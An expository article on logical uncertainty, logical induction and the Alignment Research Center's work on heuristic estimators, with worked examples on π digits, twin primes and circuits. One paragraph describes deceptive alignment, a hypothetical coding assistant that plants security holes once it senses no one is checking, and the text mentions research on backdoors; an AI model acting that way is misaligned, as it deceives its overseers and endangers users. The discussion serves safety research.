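# Heuristic arguments and logical uncertainty: the Alignment Research Center's theory of estimation without proof

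## Uncertainty about facts that computation could settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth is determined by logic or computation but which nobody has yet worked out. For example, nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and nobody has the computing power to do so in a reasonable time. Asked how likely it is to be a 7, most people answer one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this answer is odder than it looks, because nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians have not even proved that π is normal, which would guarantee that the ten digits appear equally often in the long run. Still, one in ten seems reasonable, and assigning 7 a 99% probability without any calculation would seem to be a mistake.

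Mathematicians rely on judgements of this sort. Yuan notes that before trying any divisors, a mathematician can sensibly assign a probability of about 1/ln N to a large number N being prime, or roughly one in 230 for a number near 10^100. A few minutes of trial division will then raise that probability or drop it to zero, although the mathematician has observed nothing new about the world.

That last feature separates logical from empirical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer running a known program. An onlooker may be unsure of its output because the input depended on a coin toss they did not see, and only looking at the coin will help. Or the onlooker may know both the program and the input but still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they have not calculated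 it, which they could do by thinking alone.

### Why probability theory has no room for one in ten

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that it is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, so "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is a theorem too. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of φ. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation of φ shows that φ must have probability 0. So the probability of φ must be either 0 or 1, and one has to compute the digit to find out which.

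Philosophers call the assumption behind this result logical omniscience: an ideal probabilistic reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what it accepts, whether or not anyone has found the proof. Yuan derives it from three conditions that define a coherent assignment of probabilities:

- a trivially true statement has probability 1;
- equivalent statements have equal probabilities;
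- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Once the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, every provable statement counts as equivalent to a trivial truth, so the first two conditions already give it probability 1.

By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, which are the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. A coherent reasoner can therefore still doubt a statement that holds in some models and fails in others, such as the claim that the standard axioms for the whole numbers never lead to a contradiction. A digit of π is the same in every model, so the reasoner must be certain of it.

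A well-known argument for obeying the laws of probability is too strict when applied to logical facts. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that a reasoner who breaks these laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the reasoner accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. But suppose someone sells, for ten cents, tickets that pay a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the tickets at a sure profit. Garrabrant and colleagues take this objection from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. By that standard every reasoner with limited time is irrational, so it is a poor way to tell careful guesses from careless ones.

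### From Good to the agent researchers

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker form of coherence that a reasoner with limited time might satisfy. In 1967 L. J. Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and Ian Hacking looked for weaker versions of both coherence and the Dutch book test. One remedy of this type suspends the rule about A and B until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That removes the conflict with limited thinking time, but it gives no guidance on what probability φ should have before the proof is found, which was the original question about π.

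The same gap shows up in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades about an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. A perfect Bayesian, who revises probabilities only on new evidence, should not have become more confident in the theory, because the anomaly was already known. Physicists had instead learned a logical fact, that the theory implied the anomaly. Clark Glymour raised this "problem of old evidence" in 1980, and Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that a solution to logical omniscience might help with it.

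In the 2010s, researchers on the foundations of rational agents took up the problem, mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to make very capable AI systems reliable. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a box with one chute going in and two coming out, and an elaborate contraption inside that carries a ball to one of the exits. Ordinary probability theory covers uncertainty about which contraption is in the box, but not the uncertainty of a reasoner who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will come out. Citing Gaifman (2004), they hold that almost all practical reasoning is done under this second kind of uncertainty.

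Soares and Fallenstein studied logical uncertainty because of their interest in safety. An artificial agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it works out what a plan would lead to or what a piece of software would do, and an agent that is part of the world it models can hardly avoid it. They thought that testing could not justify trust in such an agent, since it might meet situations that no test had covered. They wanted a formal account of good reasoning first, much as Claude Shannon described ideal chess play in terms of trees of moves before practical chess programs existed. Game theory and standard probability theory could not supply one, because both assume logical omniscience. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that it was unclear how far their starting point, probabilities on sentences of formal logic, would capture the reasoning of a realistic agent. A follow-up paper, which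 MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces, states that no satisfactory theory yet existed. MIRI's best-known answer was logical induction, published in 2016, which treats probabilities as prices in a market.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, asks a narrower question about trained neural networks. Every number in a trained network is stored in a file, and those numbers determine its average output over any specified range of inputs. For a network of any substantial size, however, that average is usually infeasible to calculate exactly. Anyone who estimates it is in the same position as the person with the blueprint of the box.

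### Averages, samples and networks

Dice can illustrate a few statistical terms that recur throughout the subject. The *expected value* of a random quantity X, written E[X], is its probability-weighted average, which is 3.5 for a roll of a fair die. The *variance* is the expected squared distance from that average, about 2.9 here, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, is about 1.7. The *covariance* of X and Y measures how much they vary together, and equals E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. The rolls of two separate dice have covariance 0. The top and bottom faces of a single die always add up to seven, so one is high when the other is low, and their covariance is about −2.9.

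Researchers commonly judge a method of estimation by its *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gap between estimate and truth. If two estimates of the die's average, which is 3.5, are 3.4 and 3.7, they miss by 0.1 and 0.2, and the mean squared error is 0.025.

*Monte Carlo sampling* is the obvious way to estimate an average that one cannot calculate. One runs the process many times and averages the results. The typical error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. For the die, the estimate is typically within about 0.17 of the true average after a hundred throws, and within about 0.017 after ten thousand. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many samples. People use the method so widely because it works without any understanding of the process being sampled.

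A *neural network* is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. Its adjustable numbers are its *weights*. A unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to this sum, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The result, here 2, is the unit's *activation* on that input. For the inputs 1 and 4, the sum would be −2 and the activation 0.

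The simplest common design is the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which alternates tables of weights with the nonlinear function. In the notation of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, an MLP with two hidden layers computes

M(x) = W⁽³⁾ φ( W⁽²⁾ φ( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ),

where x is the input, each W is a matrix of weights and φ, now standing for the nonlinear function, acts on each number separately. The number of units in a layer is the network's width. One of the networks in their experiments has four hidden layers and width 256, hence five matrices with 65,536 weights apiece. That is tiny beside a commercial language model, yet no one can read its average output off the page.

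Engineers train the network's weights by *gradient descent* instead of choosing them by hand. They define a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an output is, calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. If w = 2 and the input is 2, the output is 4, and if the right answer is 6, the squared error is 4. A step that moves w to 2.8 raises the output to 5.6 and lowers the squared error to 0.16.

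Engineers want to lower a network's expected loss over all the inputs it might meet. They cannot calculate this, so at each training step they average the loss over a small batch of examples. As Wu and colleagues stress, this makes ordinary training a form of Monte Carlo sampling. It therefore assigns the same loss to two networks that behave alike on every example drawn, however differently they would behave on other inputs.

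Safety researchers worry most here about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims that it would act on later. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs as long as its inputs look like tests, but plant a security hole once it finds signs that nobody is checking. If no test reproduces those signs, its test record is identical to an honest assistant's. The two assistants' weights still differ, so a method that analyzes the weights could in principle find the difference.

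### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. He writes in *AI alignment* that he worked on OpenAI's safety team from January 2017 to January 2021 and has run ARC since that March. He had worked on logical uncertainty before then, and Soares and Fallenstein cite his 2014 proposal for assigning probabilities to logical sentences.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that current machine-learning methods, scaled up far enough, would produce severely misaligned systems, and it looks for remedies that would work at any scale. Its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story of how it would eventually fail, which lets them rule out most ideas on paper. They acknowledge that they may therefore overlook methods that work only because real networks have some helpful structure. On its blog, ARC has described the focus of the work as trying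 to combine mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) with formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification).

ARC's theory work has been small for most of its history. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* records a little over $260,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) lists a larger sum, $1.4 million, but that was for a separate team that tested what advanced models could do and is now METR. Public money for alignment theory has since grown. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, and the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, for work in fields that include mathematics and learning theory.

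The main steps in ARC's theoretical work run as follows.

- April 2021: Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, presents ARC as a non-profit for research on intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want.
- Early 2022: Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!* lists two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and points applicants to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on getting a model to reveal what it knows.
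- 2022: Christiano and colleagues describe cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics through a computation step by step, as part of ARC's work on heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it.
- By 2025: ARC releases *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper on a formal notion of hidden triggers in machine-learning models.
- 2025: Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton publish on low probability estimation, the problem of putting a number on outputs too rare to turn up in samples.
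- 2025: ARC organises its agenda around the matching sampling principle, which a visitor with a background in statistical physics explains in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* as the idea that analysis of a network's workings should tell researchers at least as much as running it on data.
- May 2026: Wu and colleagues prove, for wide MLPs with random weights, that a method without samples can beat Monte Carlo sampling.

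## Logical induction and other earlier answers

Before ARC existed, researchers tried to assign probabilities to mathematical statements by defining a *prior* over all the sentences of a formal language, which is a distribution chosen before seeing any evidence. A reasoner with a coherent prior could then learn from each new fact by Bayesian conditioning.

No program can compute such a prior. Suppose one did, and gave the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. A second program could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already accepted. The accepted sentences would always have positive joint probability, so they could never contradict each other or the axioms. The second program would therefore decide every sentence of arithmetic without contradiction, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules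 out. At best, a program can output numbers that approach a coherent distribution as it runs longer.

### Priors over sentences

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines a prior that a program can approximate in this way. Demski builds a theory at random by drawing sentences one at a time, short ones more often than long ones, and keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. Testing for consistency can take forever, but a program can approximate the result by throwing out a sentence whenever it finds a contradiction. Demski also considers a more obvious approach, which feeds the known sentences as bits into a general-purpose prior over bit strings. He explains that nothing in such a prior marks the bits as logic, so the probabilities it gives to other sentences do not follow the logical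 consequences of the known ones.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues also wanted a reasoner to be able to confirm universal statements. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A reasoner who checks more and more even numbers without finding an exception should become more confident in the conjecture, and approach certainty as the checked cases approach all cases. Hutter's prior has this property, but Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable process can even approximate beliefs that have it, if those beliefs are also coherent in a weak sense and never assign a probability of 0 or 1 without proof.

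Both priors also do badly on judgements like assigning a probability of 1/10 to a particular value for an unknown digit of π. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* describes a property Q that holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100. Someone who knows this and picks a number n in that range using a complicated formula unrelated to Q should give Q(n) a probability of 0.9. Demski's prior gives about 0.5 because Q(n) and its negation are about equally long and both fit the evidence, so the random construction is about as likely to include one as the other. Jeremy Hahn lists learning from frequencies as one of the conditions for a good prior, though he calls it subtle and difficult to formalize. He reports that Demski's and Hutter's proposals both fail it.

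Christiano took a different approach in his 2014 report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, written while he was a student at Berkeley. According to the abstract MIRI published, he proposed a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. He saw the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while keeping useful inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues count his proposal among the remedies that suspend the rule about implications until the reasoner has a proof, so it has the same gap as the others.

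MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two separate tasks that the institute's researchers were working on by 2016. One was to make probabilities respect logical relations between statements, and the other was to learn from how often similar statements had turned out true. Logical induction handles both tasks with a single condition.

### A market in mathematical statements

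Garrabrant and colleagues divide reasoning into days. By day n, a *deductive process* has produced a finite list of theorems, for instance every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ that day. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The daily prices distinguish what the reasoner has already worked out from what it could still work out. For example, most people can see immediately that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a longer sum.

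A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy states how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and the reasoner must fill these orders at the published prices. Traders must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to write the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They must also respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly.

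Continuity prevents a paradox. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would trade at every price and always make money. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain exploitation with a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose the proof appears on day 10. By the end of day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that, as far as the published theorems show, could still be worthless. From day 10 each share is certainly worth a dollar, so the trader has exploited the market by risking a limited amount for a profit that grows by 50 cents a day forever.

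The formal definition values a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that is consistent, under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

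This definition covers profits on statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process has proved "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, and the holdings are worth at least $10. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering those prices.

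A bookmaker who has secretly computed a digit of π can still win money from a logical inductor, because the logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited gains at limited risk. This is how Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the objection that the Dutch book test requires omniscience.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process, and they give an algorithm for one. For a single trader, the algorithm looks for prices at which the trader has no profitable order to make. It uses an adjustment rule that adds the number of shares the trader would buy to the current price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

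new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ ordered at these prices)).

For example, a trader might order 0.6 − p shares of φ when the price is p dollars. At 40 cents it buys 0.2 of a share, and the rule raises the price to 60 cents. At 60 cents it orders nothing, so the price stays the same. When the trader orders shares of many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, if the orders vary continuously with the prices. At such prices the trader buys only at a full dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches for an approximation close enough that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n and less than a dollar in total.

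There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one large trader and sets prices to limit that trader's profits. It lists every pairing of a program with a time limit, and the k-th trader on the list joins on day k. Each trader has one copy for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It also multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b), which caps the combined losses of all the copies at $2.

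If any efficient trader could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget could too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, which would outweigh the $2 of possible losses, so its own gains would also be unlimited. But the prices keep the combined trader's total gain below a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### Ten cents for a distant digit

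Applying this to π requires a sequence of statements that are easy to write down but hard to check. Garrabrant and colleagues use statements of the form "the A(n)-th digit of π is a 7", where A(n) comes from the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. By n = 4, the position is far too large for anyone to compute the digit.

Suppose the market kept pricing the n-th claim at about 12 cents on day n. A trader could sell a share of each, collecting 12 cents and paying out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 2 cents per share. To limit its possible losses, it would wait for the deductive process to settle old bets before making many new ones. The market runs forever, so the gains would still add up without limit. If the price stayed near 8 cents, a trader could buy instead. The price of the n-th claim on day n must therefore approach 10 cents.

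The theorem behind this example requires a sequence that is random-looking in a specific sense: one claim in ten must be true both overall and in every subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's prices. Nobody has proved this for π, so the 10% is conditional on the digits being this hard to predict. Each price eventually goes to 0 or 1, when the deductive process reaches that digit.

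The market prices the other nine digits at about 10 cents each for the same reason. A separate theorem shows that when exactly one statement in a group must be true, the group's prices add up to nearly a dollar, even before anyone knows which one it is. The prices of the ten claims therefore reflect both how often each digit occurs and the fact that exactly one claim is true.

### What the criterion guarantees

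Most of the proofs describe a trader that would grow rich if the market lacked some good property. If the price of φ swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so each price must converge to a limit. The limiting prices are also coherent. The prices of theorems approach a dollar, those of contradictions approach zero, and those of undecidable statements, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, obey the laws of probability. The limiting price of an undecidable statement is strictly between zero and a dollar.

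A program could eventually be right about every provable sentence just by assigning each sentence 0 and raising it to 1 when a proof appears. The more useful theorems concern how early a logical inductor assigns accurate probabilities. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is short, but checking it means running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability a logical inductor assigns to the n-th statement on day n approaches 1, however much longer the check would take. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

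Logical inductors are also calibrated. Among decidable statements priced near 80 cents, the fraction that are true tends to 80%, if it converges. It may not converge, and then a good reasoner can have a bad record. Suppose one distant digit of π determines whether one statement is true, another determines whether the next ten are, another the next hundred, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for each statement, but partway through a block of a billion true ones, the reasoner will seem to have been badly wrong. The theorem then guarantees only that the fraction of true statements returns close to the assigned probability infinitely often.

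The theorem on self-trust relates a market's present prices to its future ones. Suppose φ is priced at 30 cents today. If the market assumes that its own price for φ will be above 95 cents on some later day, then in the long run its conditional probability for φ is at least about 95%. A related theorem shows that today's price comes to match the market's own expectation of the later price. The market can also handle sentences about their own prices. For the sentence "this sentence's price on day n will be below 80 cents", the price on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, and is so close to 80 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

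Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier authors wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed logical induction to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient betting strategies, and derived ten more from those two. Logical induction does not meet Hutter's demand about universal statements. For example, for any computable bound, a logical inductor over arithmetic eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than that bound. But its probability for the full claim that no contradiction exists stays below 1 even in the limit. Sawin and Demski proved that no computable method with logical induction's other properties could meet Hutter's demand.

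Many results follow from this one condition. This is good evidence that the condition captures part of what careful reasoning is, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use a logical inductor to estimate a particular quantity.

### Why it stays a theory

The guarantees cover only what happens eventually, with no deadline by which the price of a digit of π must be close to 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing all of a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price to zero on day 23, still leaves a logical inductor. Someone who needs an estimate on a given day therefore has no guarantee about that day's prices.

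The algorithm is also extremely slow. It searches for prices by trial and error, and for each candidate it checks the combined trader's gains under every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. Thirty sentences have more than a billion assignments, and the number of traders grows every day. The algorithm also can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Its inventors describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

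Even with unlimited computing power, the prices would still come without an argument that a person could check or improve. A price of 10 cents is the point at which the orders of a great many programs balance. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, acknowledges that the mechanism for updating beliefs is "not very transparent" and leaves open whether a more principled account of single updates exists.

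Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes seemed to make the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) more likely, and Garrabrant and colleagues open by asking how much more likely. Logical induction guarantees that the probability it assigns to the conjecture converges, but it does not determine how far Zhang's proof should move that probability when the proof appears. ARC's later work makes arguments of this kind an explicit input to the estimate.

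### Estimators from complexity theory

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, approached logical uncertainty through average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard a problem is on typical inputs. Kosoy continued this work with Alexander Appel. The theory starts with a yes-or-no problem and a probability distribution over its inputs. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer on input x is yes and 0 if it is no, and suppose f(x) takes too long to compute. An estimator P is a polynomial-time program that outputs a number for each x, which can be read as the probability that the answer is yes.

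The estimator is optimal if its errors are uncorrelated with anything that an efficient program can compute. In symbols, for every efficiently computable function S with bounded values,

E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x)] ≈ 0,

where the left side must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Suppose the answer is yes for 60% of even inputs and 40% of odd inputs, and even and odd inputs are equally common. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 is right on average, but its errors correlate with whether the input is even, which any program can check. Outputting 0.6 for even inputs and 0.4 for odd ones removes that correlation and lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.24.

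The same correction works whenever the errors correlate with some efficient S. Subtracting a suitable multiple of S from the estimate gives another efficient estimator with a smaller mean squared error. An optimal estimator's errors therefore don't correlate with any efficient S. Traders play a similar role in logical induction, since they would profit from any lasting bias they could detect.

Kosoy proves that such estimators exist in some settings and obey close analogues of the laws of probability. They are also fast by definition, whereas a logical inductor may need far more time than the traders it must withstand. The tradeoff is that their guarantee covers only an average over the chosen distribution of inputs. To estimate a single digit of π, someone would first have to choose which other digits to average it with, and the estimate for that digit could still be far off without violating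 the guarantee.

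## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

None of the methods above takes an argument as input. But mathematicians who cannot prove something can usually still give a reason for their best guess. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a program could accept such reasons and return the estimate they support. In a blog post with the same title, the Alignment Research Center called this problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows).

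A *heuristic argument* supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it, and further arguments can revise the estimate. Unlike a correct proof, which settles a question for good, a heuristic argument can be reasonable at every step and still lose its force when someone notices a fact it left out. Philosophers call such reasoning *defeasible*.

Nearly all the steps in the arguments that interest ARC are ordinary deduction. The exception is the *presumption of independence*. To estimate the average of a product XY without knowing how X and Y are related, one multiplies their averages:

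E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

For two events, the presumption of independence means estimating the probability that both occur by multiplying their individual probabilities, until someone shows a correlation. This is hard to avoid when an estimate is required, because without further information there is no more reason to expect a positive correlation than a negative one. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the rule in a 2012 blog post, but number theorists and physicists had relied on it long before. Christiano and colleagues don't claim the rule is new. They want a formal version that specifies when the presumption applies and how an argument should change it.

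### Counting twin primes below one million

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/ln² n, which is about one in 190 for n near a million. Adding these probabilities for every n below a million gives an estimate of 6,247 pairs.

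The two events are not independent, however. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if n is odd then so is n + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9. For n and n + 2 it is only 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. For every prime p above 2, the same reasoning gives a factor of (1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

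| Fact taken into account | Factor | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the primes | | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 0.966 | 8,248 |

The actual number is 8,169, so the last estimate is about 1% too high. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters as the range grows. The conjecture fits the available data, but nobody has proved it, so a new fact about the primes could still overturn the estimate.

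Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can fail: by chance, or because of a correlation that nobody has noticed. Chance can explain why there are four pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 when the corrected method predicts one or two. The estimated probabilities do not allow for unnoticed correlations. For example, one of any two neighbouring numbers n and n + 1 is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes. The first step of the method, applied to n and n + 1, would again predict about 6,247 pairs of primes below a million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1.

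Fermat's last theorem, a less obvious case, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Treating "is a sum of two n-th powers" and "is an n-th power" as independent gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4, but a probability of 1 for n = 3. For cubes, the expected number of solutions with a and b up to a million is about three. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is that a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues regard such a reversal as unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the same heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly,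 and mathematicians found one in 1988.

Assuming independence by default can also give an estimate that is wrong by an enormous factor. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) illustrates this with a Sudoku example credited to Mark Xu. A valid grid has no repeated digit in any of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Treating those 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are all correct, and treating the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Much of the gap comes from ignoring one correlation. If three side-by-side boxes and two of the rows across them are correct, the third row must be correct too. Allowing for this correlation in both rows and columns raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

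### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof. It reports that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the proof is invalid. A *heuristic estimator* would be the counterpart for heuristic arguments. It is a hypothetical efficient algorithm whose inputs are a formal expression X, such as "the number of twin primes below one million", and a set of formal arguments π₁, …, πₙ. Its output is a number,

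Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ),

which is the best estimate of X given those arguments. If X is a statement, the number is its probability. The estimator must return a default even when it has no arguments. It accepts several at once because none of them is final: if Alice has a reason for a high estimate and Bob has a reason for a low one, the estimator has to combine the two.

A program can meet this definition and still be useless. Christiano and colleagues describe a program whose arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds on X. It returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds, or 0 if it has none. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The product AB is 1 only if both are 1, so a sensible estimate is 1/4, but the program returns 1/2. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these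 four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

To rule out such behaviour, Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have. The estimate of a constant must be that constant, since there is nothing to be uncertain about. The midpoint program violates this by returning 0 for the number 7 when it has no proof of bounds. The estimator must also be linear, as ordinary averages are:

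Ẽ(aX + bY, π₁, …, πₙ) = a Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) + b Ẽ(Y, π₁, …, πₙ).

Without linearity, the estimate of a sum can contradict the estimates of its parts, as happens with the four products.

Another requirement, respect for proofs, makes heuristic arguments at least as powerful as proofs. If X ≥ 0 can be proved, there must be a matching heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator is given. An estimator would violate this requirement if it returned −3 for the number of twin primes in some range and no argument could correct it. Combined with linearity, respect for proofs also means that a proof of X = Y can make the estimates of X and Y equal.

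An estimate should depend only on the content of the arguments, so adding irrelevant arguments, repeating arguments or changing their order must make no difference. A program that averaged every number in its arguments would change its twin-prime estimate if someone gave it the height of a mountain. One that always followed the latest argument would give different answers depending on whether Alice or Bob went last. One that raised its estimate by 1% for each favourable argument would let Alice increase the estimate by repeating herself.

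The remaining property, the presumption of independence, requires that Ẽ(XY) equal Ẽ(X) · Ẽ(Y) if the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related. The midpoint program's estimate of 1/2 for AB breaks this rule. Christiano and colleagues state this property and the one about irrelevant arguments only informally, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think that they are related", and much of the problem's difficulty lies in defining them.

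They deliberately do not require each valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because even a perfect estimator will sometimes do worse after learning a true fact. The correction for divisibility by 2 is valid, but it moves the twin-prime estimate from 6,247 to 12,494, which is further from the true count of 8,169. Their own example is a sum A + B + C where each term is +1 or −1. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate from 0 to 1, but if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1 and the old estimate was closer.

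### Circuits that use an input twice

Christiano and colleagues propose looking for an estimator in a simple setting, boolean circuits. A boolean circuit computes one bit from several input bits through a fixed sequence of gates, such as AND or XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The task is to estimate the probability that the circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is a fair coin toss. The simplest method goes through the gates in order and calculates each gate's probability of outputting 1 as if its two inputs were independent.

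This method can fail when a circuit uses an input twice. Consider a circuit with one input z and two gates. The first gate inverts z, and the second outputs 1 if z is 1 and the first gate's output is 0. Each of these conditions has probability 1/2, so the method returns 1/4. But the first gate outputs 0 exactly when z is 1, so the true probability is 1/2.

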